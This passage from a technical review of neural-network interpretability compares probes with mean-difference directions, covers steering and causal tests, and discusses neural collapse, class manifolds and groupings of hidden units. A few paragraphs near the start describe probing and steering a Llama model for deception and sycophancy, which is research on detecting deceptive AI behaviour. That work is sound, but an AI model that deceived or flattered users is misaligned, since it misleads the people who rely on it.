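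The choice of readout sometimes makes little difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic-regression and mean-difference directions for compassion and honesty in two models. In three of the four cases, the average cosine between the two directions was at least 0.94 (an angle of 20 degrees or less). In the fourth, honesty in a Qwen model, it was 0.80 (about 37 degrees), and the two classes also overlapped more.

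Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected best on new kinds of data, and the mean difference steered best. The reverse held for sycophancy, here agreement with a user's false claim, where a mean-difference probe detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. They suspect their data caused the reversal, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the last word, while the mean difference used for steering was averaged over the whole reply.

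Bajwa and Poesio also measured the effects of steering in two ways, and the results often disagreed. Steering changed the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive or high-stakes, but on new kinds of data it barely changed how the model behaved when writing a reply. So a direction that causally affects one output can have almost no effect on another.

### Directions with almost no variance

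The tilt in the two-unit example is at least useful for classification. A probe can also tilt because of chance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each principal component of the activations, such a probe has the weight

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a component with a variance of 10 and a covariance of 5 gets a weight of 0.5. A component with a variance of only 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. Setting λ/n to 0.01 cuts the second weight to about 0.1 and leaves the first almost unchanged.

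Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. To test a direction, they swapped two people's positions along it and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. They also trained a third direction on the results of such swaps, without regard to how well it decoded.

| Direction | Error as a probe | Error after a swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
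|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error is also 13.7 with no intervention, so the most accurate probe found a direction that the model does not use. That direction was nearly at right angles to the one that worked. Even the best direction only halved the error, so none of the directions captures everything the model uses to produce a birth year.

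Testing the probe on new examples would have exposed the problem here, since the unpenalized probe's error jumped to 0.38. It would not have exposed the problem in the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In that model, the unpenalized probe was about ten times more accurate than the penalized one on held-out sequences, yet intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. They recommend choosing the penalty based on intervention results.

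### Where activations lie and what reads them

A probe vector and a change in activation behave differently when the scale of the activations changes, even though both are lists with one number per unit and so are tempting to add together. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger but doesn't change the function the network computes.

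Doing this to the second unit in the example leaves the mean difference at (2, 0) but changes the discriminant from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.08), so the angle between them falls from 39 degrees to about 5. Adding the mean difference to an activation has the same effect in both versions of the network, but adding the probe vector has a different effect in each, even though the networks are equivalent and the probe classifies every input the same way. I think this is the best reason to prefer the mean difference as a first guess for an intervention.

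In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe adding a probe vector to an activation as a "type mismatch". In their terms, activations belong to a primal space and probe vectors to its dual, the space of linear functions that assign a score to each activation. Their remedy applies to an activation that feeds directly into a softmax output:

1. Compute the probabilities of all the possible output tokens (words or parts of words).
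2. Average the tokens' output vectors, weighted by those probabilities. This average is the activation's dual coordinate.
3. Add a multiple of the probe vector to the dual coordinate.
4. Find the activation that has the new dual coordinate.

Park and colleagues proved that, among all activations with a given probe score, this one gives the output distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. For instance, after "He is my", an ideal intervention on gender would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The proof takes the probe as given, so the intervention will still be bad if the probe is.

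The two spaces can also have different shapes, as Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed, the activations traced a smooth curve.

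They then trained a set of probes to recognise nine values of the mean, with accuracy from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. The probe vectors turned gradually as the mean increased. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 also worked on nearby pairs of values, but did worse on more distant pairs. No single direction represented the mean over the whole range, and moving activations in a straight line between the ends of the curve also widened the predicted spread.

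Sarfati and colleagues compare activations to the land on a map, and features to properties of that land, such as country or elevation. Knowing the coastline doesn't tell you where the borders are. Similarly, points can wind upward in a three-dimensional spiral and still be separable by parallel planes if their classes depend only on height. A linear probe can therefore be accurate even when the data are curved.

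### A feature that no straight cut can find

All the readouts so far fail when two classes have the same mean and differ only in spread. A small text classifier, set as a puzzle for AI safety students, has a feature whose classes differ in this way. The classifier detects eight things in short texts, including a food, a country, a colour and a question, each with more than 95% accuracy. One of its hidden layers has 64 ReLU units.

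Linear probes on this layer found seven of the eight features almost perfectly. For "country", the probe scored a random text with the feature above one without it only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. A small nonlinear network trained on the same activations reached 99%, so the activations did contain the information. Assigning each text to the nearest centroid also failed, at 49.5% accuracy.

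The next attempt was a second-order boundary, x·Ax + w·x + b = 0, where A is a symmetric matrix. Unlike a plane, such a surface can enclose a region or mark off a slab. The boundary reached 97% when fitted to the first eight principal components. The eigenvectors of A give the axes of the surface, and the eigenvalues show how strongly the score curves along each. One eigenvalue was more than three times as large as any other, so the score curved mainly along one axis.

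That axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the linear probe for "food", so the layer stores two features along nearly the same direction. A text mentions food if its position on the food axis is positive, and a country if its position is close to zero on either side. Food and countries appeared independently of each other in the test texts, so co-occurrence doesn't explain the overlap.

Later layers can easily use this arrangement. If u is the position along the axis, two ReLU units can compute the distance from zero as ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). The fit alone doesn't prove that this network does so. Moving activations along the axis and measuring the change in the "country" output would test it directly. Because the puzzle is about a feature that is hard to find, it is weak evidence of how often networks store features this way. But it does show that a feature can be present even when a linear probe for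 it performs at chance.

### Did the probe learn the property itself?

Using more powerful probes to resolve the puzzle creates a new problem, because the more a probe can compute, the less we learn from its success about the layer it was trained on. For example, a second-order probe can compute XOR from the raw inputs as x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, so it would find XOR perfectly before the network had done anything.

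The objection has little force against the "country" result. The square of a text's position along the food axis predicted "country" at 98% with no further fitting. The axis came from a probe trained on food labels, so the probe could not have learned about countries from its training. Most nonlinear probes lack such a check.

Control tasks are a more general reply. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorizing words. If "dog" is nearly always a noun in the data, a probe can usually label it correctly just by recognizing the word. A control task gives each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. A probe that does much better on the real labels than on the random ones is detecting more than word identity. Bullinaria's random groups of words served the same purpose.

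However, a control task tests only the probe, not whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used a penalized linear probe with a shuffled-label control to test whether language models represent which of two events causes the other. It compared the probe with the models' yes-or-no answers to the same questions and concluded that the models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers.

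Another reply is to restrict the probe. A linear probe can't compute XOR from two inputs, and a penalty on its weights limits it further. But a linear probe misses the "country" feature. Linearity also isn't enough, because Emneby and colleagues' unpenalized probe was linear and still found a direction that the model ignored.

The remaining option is to intervene on the activations, either by adding a direction or by removing it, which means setting every activation's position along it to the average. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) did both and compared its additions with random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. The choice of direction matters for removal too. In the two-unit example, removing the mean-difference direction leaves only the second unit, where the classes have identical distributions. Removing the probe's direction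 instead leaves the class means 1.25 apart, and a new probe could still classify 68% of inputs correctly. If the network's behaviour survived removal of the probe's direction, the network could still be using the feature.

Some directions pass these tests clearly. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) computed a direction as the mean difference between activations for "yes" and "no" verdicts on whether an answer was correct. Adding one standard deviation along this direction raised the logit for "correct" relative to "incorrect" by 2.39, compared with 0.002 for directions fitted to shuffled labels and 0.0001 for random ones. The effect had the expected sign in all 14 main comparisons. But moving from minus one to plus one standard deviation increased the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points. With lettered answers in place of "yes" and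 "no", the logit effect fell to 1.30, or to 0.46 when the letters were swapped, so part of the direction may have encoded the word "yes" rather than the judgment.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a truth probe were causal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary for their model, Gemma-2-9B, had 16,384 directions. They ranked these by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

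The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 directions. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the model's answer was not especially sensitive to most of the directions the probe weighted heavily. Removing 16 shared directions flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for directions that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the directions on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller: removing shared directions flipped 12% of the answers, and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

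They got better results by also considering how active each direction was. A direction can align well with the probe but rarely appear in the activations, so removing it changes almost nothing. Removing the 16 directions that contributed most to the probe's score flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 chosen by alignment alone.

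## Why does training pull activations into separated clusters?

The difference between two class means is a good readout when each class forms a compact group far from the others. Ordinary training tends to produce such groups in the last hidden layer, although a network can classify inputs correctly without them. The XOR network places the two inputs with answer 0 farther apart than any other pair and still classifies both correctly.

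Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. This loss keeps falling even after the network classifies every training example correctly. It is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 0.010 when p is 0.99, and it approaches zero only as p approaches 1.

Each answer k has a vector of output weights, w_k, and its logit is the dot product of w_k with the last hidden activation, plus a bias. The loss falls fastest when the activation moves along

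w_correct − (p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_C w_C),

where C is the number of classes. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first answer is correct, this direction is 0.3w_1 − 0.2w_2 − 0.1w_3. It points towards the weights for the correct answer and away from the others, especially the strongest rival. The same holds for every input of the class, and the push is strongest where p is lowest, so stragglers catch up with the rest.

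The push nearly disappears once an answer is confident, as it did in Bullinaria's network, but it never reaches zero. Modern training often continues long after the network makes its last error on the training data. It also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, which affects the shape of the clusters.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after the training error reaches zero. They trained three kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets and continued to push the loss down. Let m_k be the centroid of class k, measured from the average of all the centroids. Four things happened together in the last hidden layer:

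- The spread within each class shrank towards zero.
- The vectors m_k approached equal length, and the cosine between every two of them approached −1/(C − 1).
- The output weights w_k lined up with m_k.
- The network's answer became the class with the nearest centroid.

This is called neural collapse. With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2, so they are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, or about 96 degrees, and with a thousand the angle is almost exactly 90 degrees. This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, makes the smallest angle between any two of C equally long vectors as large as possible.

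The fourth property follows from the others. If all the m_k have the same length, the centroid nearest to an activation h is the one with the largest h·m_k. If the weights also point along the centroids, that centroid's class has the highest logit. In a fully collapsed layer, the difference between two class means is therefore the direction the network uses to distinguish the two classes.

The usual measure of the first property compares the covariance within classes to the covariance of the centroids, and is zero at full collapse. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers for 300 passes through the data. In the last hidden layer, the measure fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

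### An argument with free activations

The standard explanation ignores everything before the last hidden layer. It treats the activation of each training input as a free variable that training can place anywhere, and minimizes the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the activations and output weights. With equally common classes and enough dimensions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

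1. *Spread.* For fixed output weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the activation, so the loss at a class's mean is no higher than the average loss over the class. The average squared length of the activations equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. Moving every activation to the class mean therefore never raises the loss, and it lowers the penalty.
2. *Ties among wrong answers.* For a given average lead of the correct logit over the others, the loss is lowest when the wrong answers tie. With three classes, leads of 6 and 2 give a loss of 0.129, but leads of 4 and 4 give 0.036.
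3. *Alignment.* For vectors of given lengths, the dot product w_k·m_k is largest when the two point the same way.
4. *Even spacing.* If the weights line up with the means and the wrong answers tie, every pair of means has the same dot product. A component shared by all the means would add length without raising the average lead, so the means sum to zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with any one mean, for means of length r, gives r² + (C − 1)r² cos θ = 0, and so cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

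In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) credit this "unconstrained features model" to Mixon and colleagues. They also report the main criticism of it, which is that a real network has to compute its activations from the data. The weights needed for that may incur a larger or smaller penalty than the model's penalty on length, and the activations move differently during training than free variables would.

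Súkeník and colleagues showed that depth can remove the first difficulty. In a ResNet or a transformer, each block adds its output to its input. Suppose a chain of L such blocks has to multiply a number by e^a. Each block can multiply it by about 1 + a/L, using a weight of a/L, so the sum of the squared weights is a²/L. With enough blocks, moving the activations to the best positions adds almost nothing to the sum of squared weights, which leaves the problem with free activations. They proved that the best solutions for such networks get arbitrarily close to collapse as depth grows.

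That proof covers blocks with a single linear layer. Most transformers have two linear layers in the relevant part of each block, so the penalty does not shrink with depth. The result holds for them only if the weight penalty is made weaker as blocks are added. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which collapse otherwise fails. A theorem about the best solution also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds it, so Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews. The deeper networks collapsed more.

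### More classes than dimensions

The even arrangement of C vectors needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Three vectors at 120 degrees fit in a plane, but four equally spaced ones need three dimensions, where they point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The best arrangement of four in a plane is a cross, in which each vector has a cosine of 0 with two of the others and −1 with the third. These cosines still average −1/3, as the formula requires, but they are no longer equal.

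Language models far exceed this limit. Their classes are the possible next tokens, and they usually have tens of thousands of tokens but only hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small transformers, whose last layers had between 64 and 1,024 dimensions, on simple children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens.

Larger models and longer training reduced the spread within each token's class relative to the distance between classes. The class centroids moved towards an even scattering over a sphere, which doesn't require equal angles between them. The average cosine between centroids fell to about 0.001, but the cosines varied more from pair to pair in larger models, so some tokens overlapped much more than others. The nearest centroid matched the model's prediction more often as models grew.

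However, the output weights did not line up with the centroids. Unlike in a collapsed image classifier, therefore, one can't assume that the difference between two tokens' mean activations is the direction the model uses to choose between them.

Another reason, besides lack of room, is that many contexts have several correct continuations. More than half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", for example, and a comma followed in only about three quarters of those. The best activation for this context gives the comma a probability of about 0.75, so it can't belong to a cluster where the comma is nearly certain. Súkeník and colleagues note that their collapse result doesn't apply here, because it assumes that identical contexts always have the same label. Tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and language models rarely train long enough to bring the loss near zero.

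Even so, partial collapse was correlated with better predictions. Wu and Papyan compared 21 models of the same size that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement between the nearest centroid and the model's answer accounted for 49% of the variation in their loss on new text, and the spread within classes accounted for 19%. These were small models trained for a single pass, and the correlation doesn't show that collapse caused the improvement.

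### Separation from layer to layer

Collapse describes the last hidden layer, but the classes have to come apart somewhere before it. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV) to track this without training a probe. It first scales every unit to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ½. Then, in a layer of n units,

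GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √n.

The score is 0 for randomly shuffled labels, and lower scores mean better separation. Two well-separated round clusters in a plane, with centres 1.41 apart and a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis, score −0.72. With a standard deviation of 1, they overlap and score −0.14. Two equally large classes that have each shrunk to a point score −1, but ten such classes cannot score below about −0.75.

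Schilling and colleagues measured the GDV of test images in fully connected networks with up to 15 layers. On MNIST, it fell from the first layer onwards. On CIFAR-10, it started at −0.03, stayed level or rose for about five layers, then fell to only about −0.1. Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve, with the shallower ones ending earlier on it.

Schilling and colleagues suggest that a network learning to separate classes first mixes them because difficult data need some preparatory transformations. The apparent mixing may also reflect the GDV's reliance on distance, since an early layer can make the classes easier to separate with a plane while spreading each of them out. In the XOR network's hidden layer, for example, a straight line separates the answers perfectly, yet two inputs with the same answer are on average 1.12 apart, only slightly less than the 1.21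 between inputs with different answers.

There is some evidence that training makes classes less separated in early layers and more separated in later ones. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) tracked the total variance within classes divided by the variance between them. During training, this ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones. They connect the pattern to a 2019 finding by Ansuini and colleagues that the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations first grows from layer to layer and then shrinks.

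The later layers may add little to accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues described a "tunnel effect", in which the first layers make the classes linearly separable and the remaining ones, the "tunnel", mostly compress them. Sciandra and colleagues used the variance ratio to find the start of the tunnel during training, replaced the layers after it with a small classifier, and kept about the same accuracy. Tight clusters in the last layers can thus be a by-product of training that the network doesn't need for correct answers.

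Not every network shows the early rise. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that, once training was under way, the spread within classes relative to the centroids fell at every layer of their networks. Their networks were shallower than most of the others, and their measure weights some directions more than others, so it's hard to say which difference explains the different result.

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact law for networks without nonlinear functions. Every layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by the same factor, roughly 1 − r/N, where N is the width and r depends on the data and the architecture. L layers therefore multiply the ratio by about exp(−rL/N), so doubling both depth and width leaves the total reduction nearly unchanged. In trained linear networks,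 the ratio shrank more slowly in the first layers and followed the law only after them. The derivation assumes that all pairs of classes are equally similar, which is rarely true of real data.

A similar collapse happens in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. According to *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), a collapsed layer keeps the variation that tracks the target and suppresses the rest.

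### The radius and dimension of a class

A single number for spread leaves out its shape. The points that all the inputs of one class produce in a layer form a *class manifold*, which one can describe by a radius and a dimension. A simple radius is the root-mean-square distance of the points from their centroid, usually compared with the distance to other classes. A common estimate of the dimension is (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …), where λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances along the principal components. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2.

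Suppose two classes of normally distributed points have centroids 4 apart, and each class has a radius of 2. If all the spread lies along the line between the centroids, the standard deviation in that direction is 2, and a boundary halfway between the classes misclassifies 16% of the points. If the same spread covers 100 directions equally, the standard deviation in each is only 0.2. The boundary is then ten standard deviations from each centroid, and almost no points cross it.

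In *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026), Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with showing in 2020 that training makes class manifolds progressively easier to separate with planes in later layers. Mamou and colleagues observed a similar separation in language models the same year. The manifold approach still applies where collapse is incomplete, because it doesn't require a class to shrink to a point.

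### Training inputs and new inputs

Nearly all the theory of collapse concerns training inputs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed that training images usually collapse but found that test images do not, a difference that was clear in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that larger training sets gave tighter clusters for test images but looser ones for training images.

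They argue that complete collapse on new data is implausible. If, however small the training set, every new input landed on the point for its correct class, a network could classify perfectly after training on ten examples. A weaker condition, that every new input lands on one of the class points but possibly the wrong one, is possible in principle. They didn't observe this either, and it wouldn't guarantee correct answers.

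Researchers with the opposing view describe the same gap as a delay. In *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an AIhub interview about follow-up work to the original paper, they reported that test data collapse too, "but at a much slower rate".

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect some carry-over. For two classes, let V_1 and V_2 be the mean squared distances of the points from their centroids, and d the distance between the centroids. Their measure is

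(V_1 + V_2) / (2d²).

They proved that, with high probability, its value on new inputs is not much larger than on the training inputs. The allowance for error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training inputs per class, so four times as much data halves it.

This is compatible with the negative result because Galanti and colleagues' bound becomes tight as the training set grows, whereas Hui and colleagues fix the training set and consider training that continues forever. With a fixed amount of data, new inputs can form fairly tight clusters that never shrink to points. Collapse on the training data also doesn't guarantee good answers on new data. Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes experiments in which networks trained with different optimizers all collapsed on the training set but differed in test performance.

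### What survives inside a class

If neural collapse reduced each class to a single point, one could read only the class from its activations. Gaukstad and colleagues think something close to this happens in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and say that little structure remains within each class. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disagrees and argues that the activations researchers have inspected do not support neural collapse.

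Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, found that activations can form subclusters within a class. They trained two image classifiers on MNIST, one with 20 units in the last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both got 99.0% of the test digits right and grouped the digits by class. The wide network also had separate subclusters for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. In a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, cars separated by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

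These observations come from flattened two-dimensional maps, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are. A second experiment by Gilboa and Gur-Ari is more convincing. They trained networks to sort photographs into three broad categories, such as aquatic mammals, then retrained only the output layer to recognize specific kinds, such as dolphins and whales. Wider networks did much better at the new task, although width made almost no difference to the original one. Their activations contained extra distinctions that the original task did not require.

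A small spread within a class can also carry a lot of information. The collapse measure compares this spread to the distance between classes, so a value near zero shows that the spread is relatively small, not that it is random. A new output layer can use small differences by giving them large weights. Collapse makes the structure inside a class harder to see in a plot or a cluster tree, but a probe may still recover it.

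The relations between hidden units don't become simpler either. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto computed the correlations between units separately for each class and summarized them as a network of connections. When they split a class into two random halves, the summaries for the halves differed 14 to 242 times more at the end of training than at the start. In the last hidden layer, 24 to 56% of units were silent for all the training images of a typical class, and most of these units were active for some other class. Removing often-silent units did not eliminate the increase in the difference between halves. The increase may be partly because correlations ignore scale, so in a nearly collapsed class they describe only the small variation that is left.

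### Classes the network was never trained on

Galanti and colleagues argue that clusters should also form for classes absent from training, provided the network has learned many classes and the new ones come from the same general population as those. A few examples are then enough to locate a new class's centroid, which would explain why a simple classifier on top of a large pretrained network can learn from so little data.

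Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, worked out which new classes should benefit. They analysed a two-layer network after one step of training on two classes. That step adds a component to the features that depends on the input only through its position along one direction, β, which is essentially the difference between the training classes' average inputs. For a new class with average input μ, the product β·μ determines what happens:

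- If β·μ is large in either direction, the new class forms a tight cluster.
- If it is close to zero, the network treats the class much as it did before training, through its random starting weights.
- Two new classes separate well if their values are large and have opposite signs. If the signs are the same, the two fall close together.

A network trained to distinguish cats from lorries should therefore separate lions from vans but not lions from tigers. In experiments with photographs of cars, birds, clothing and other products, new classes mostly clustered better when the training classes came from the same domain. Adding more training classes helped only when they were related.

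The same reasoning helps explain why Hui and colleagues found cases where more collapse worsened performance on a new task. Tighter clusters help when the new categories fall into different old ones. But if the new categories subdivide an old one, as dolphins and whales subdivide aquatic mammals, collapse shrinks the differences needed to tell them apart.

Distance can also understate how well new classes separate. Schilling and colleagues passed images from Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, through a ResNet trained on the much larger ImageNet, and the GDV did not fall rapidly at any of the network's 175 layers. A linear probe might still separate the classes, because the GDV has the same weakness as distance-based clustering had with Bullinaria's exception words.

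## What do groups of hidden units respond to?

The clusters described so far are groups of inputs. One can also group hidden units, either by how similarly they respond across the data or by which outputs they drive. These two methods can produce different groups, as they do for the two hidden units of the XOR network.

### Units that rise and fall together

Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016), in *TreeView*, grouped units as a step towards explaining a network with a decision tree. Their test network had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units. It sorted small patches of outdoor photographs into seven classes, such as sky, grass and cement, using 19 measurements of each patch. The method has four steps:

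1. Cluster the hidden units by their activations over the whole training set. Each group of units is called a factor.
2. Within each factor, cluster the training inputs using only that factor's units. Each input now has one cluster label per factor.
3. For each factor, train a random forest (many decision trees that vote) to predict the cluster label directly from the input measurements.
4. Train a single decision tree to predict the class from the cluster labels.

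The resulting tree shows which factors rule out which classes. For one patch, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window, but it took three more to rule out cement. For a window the network misclassified, the factors could not clearly distinguish window from foliage.

The network was 96% accurate and the tree was 94% accurate, so they could still disagree on up to 10% of inputs. Moreover, for a new input the tree relies on the random forests' predictions, not the network's activations. The tree's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how the network reaches its answers. Lu and colleagues had a better check on their rule extraction because they tested the network itself.

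*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, maps units on a plane by multidimensional scaling. It defines the dissimilarity of two units as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation of their activations over a set of images. Because of the absolute value, two units with a correlation of −1 land on the same spot.

Rauber and colleagues mapped the last hidden layer of a network for MNIST digits and coloured each unit by how well it distinguished 8s from other digits. Before training, the units that best distinguished 8s were scattered across the map. After training, they were next to each other, and the same happened for every other digit. The researchers concluded that training creates sets of related units that work together.

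Part of this follows from arithmetic, though. If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with "is an 8", their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, so good detectors of the same class will always be neighbours on such a map, whether or not the later layers combine them. Training clearly did produce units that detect 8s well.

A single unit can also respond to something more specific than a class. In a network for photographs of house numbers, each digit formed two activation clusters, one for dark digits on light backgrounds and one for light digits on dark backgrounds. Unit 460 responded mainly to 3s on light backgrounds. It also responded strongly to a 5 that looked rather like a 3, also on a light background.

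### One filter at a time

Correlations between units don't measure how the units affect the output. In *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) measured which labels each unit supports when it acts alone. They studied VGG-16, an image classifier whose first 13 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Pooling then shrinks each filter's output grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. After pooling, a filter in layer 2 has 256 activations, but a filter in layer 13 has only one.

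Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train VGG-16 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and freeze its weights.
2. Connect a chosen layer directly to ten new output units, and train only the new weights.
3. Set all the new weights to zero except those from one filter.
4. Run the 10,000 test images through the network. For each pair of labels i and j, add up the input that output j receives from images of label i. Divide the resulting 10 × 10 matrix by its largest entry.
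5. Replace every entry above 0.3 with 1 and every other entry with 0.
6. Reorder the labels so that the 1s form square blocks along the diagonal. Count any 1s outside the blocks as noise.

When a block contains three labels, images of any of the three drive the outputs for all three. Tzach and colleagues call this set of labels a cluster, which is different from a cluster of inputs or a group of units. Filters with the same label set form a unit group.

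In layer 13, each filter has a single activation, so entry (i, j) of the matrix is the filter's mean activation for label i times its weight to output j. Suppose the mean activations are 1 for cats, 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for deer, the weights to those outputs are 1, 0.9 and 0.7, and everything else is near zero. The smallest entry in the block for these three labels is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the label set is cat, dog and deer.

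However, the cat output has the largest weight, so it gets the most input from this filter whatever the image is. Tzach and colleagues observed that each filter in layer 13, on its own, produced the same label for every image. A filter can only narrow the answer to a shortlist. The matrix also doesn't show why those labels go together. Cats, dogs and deer might share one property, such as fur, or the filter might respond to several unrelated ones.

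Averages over four trained networks show how the filters change with depth:

| Layer | Accuracy of new output layer | Noise entries per filter | Label sets per filter | Mean labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.725 | 19.6 | 1.36 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 18.3 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.931 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.62 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.88 |

In layers 2 and 4, a typical filter drives a few outputs for almost every kind of image, which accounts for most of the noise. In layer 13, each of the 512 filters has one label set, and two thirds of the sets contain exactly three labels.

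Each filter in layer 13 has only one activation, which partly explains the single set. With one activation, the product of entries (i, j) and (j, i) equals the product of the diagonal entries for labels i and j. If both diagonal entries are above 0.3, at least one of the other two must be as well. A filter in layer 13 therefore can't have two label sets without noise between them. This restriction doesn't apply to filters in layer 10, which have four activations each.

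### Why a third of the filters made no difference

With 512 filters and about three labels per filter, each of the ten labels should appear in about 512 × 3 / 10 ≈ 150 filters. The actual counts were close to this for every label. Tzach and colleagues then roughly estimated how clearly the correct output stands out. They assumed that a filter adds 1 to each output in its label set when the image has one of those labels, and almost nothing otherwise.

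For an image of a cat, the roughly 150 filters with "cat" in their sets add 150 to the cat output. They also add 2 × 150 = 300 to the other nine outputs combined, or about 33 to each. The ratio is 150/33, or about 4.5, because all the active filters have "cat" in their sets, while their other labels are spread over nine outputs. Filters that omit a label tend to send it a small negative input, which is why Tzach and colleagues put the ratio above 5.

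They then removed about 150 of the 512 filters at random, and accuracy stayed at about 0.94. The estimate explains this well, because the ratio of 9/2 doesn't depend on the number of filters. With 362 left, the correct output gets about 109 and each wrong one about 24. Chance variation matters more with fewer filters. If the filters vary independently, the correct output's lead in standard deviations is proportional to the square root of the number of filters, so 362 filters keep 84% of it.

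Label coverage also matters. Ten labels form only 120 possible sets of three, so about 350 filters can still cover every label evenly. Silencing many filters that share a label substantially reduces accuracy.

But neural collapse would also predict that the network can do without these filters, because ten evenly spaced class centroids need only nine dimensions, so the removal experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

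### Is this "the mechanism" of deep learning?

Tzach and colleagues point out that their matrices contain averages over the test set, and that individual images can differ greatly from the average. This seriously limits how well the matrices can explain accuracy, since the network classifies images one at a time. The averages also do not explain the errors on new images. The label sets and noise in layer 13 were almost identical for training and test images, even though the network gets nearly all the training images right and about 6% of the test images wrong.

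The new output layer is a second problem, because the procedure bypasses VGG-16's own fully connected layers, which come after layer 13. The replacement is effectively a linear probe with ten outputs, so the matrix shows which labels a filter could support rather than which ones it supports in the original network. Bullinaria's fitted directions show how much the two can differ.

The estimate is also partly circular, because any output layer that classifies well this way must usually send more input to the right output than to the wrong ones. The more informative finding is that the filters contribute evenly and that each supports only a few labels.

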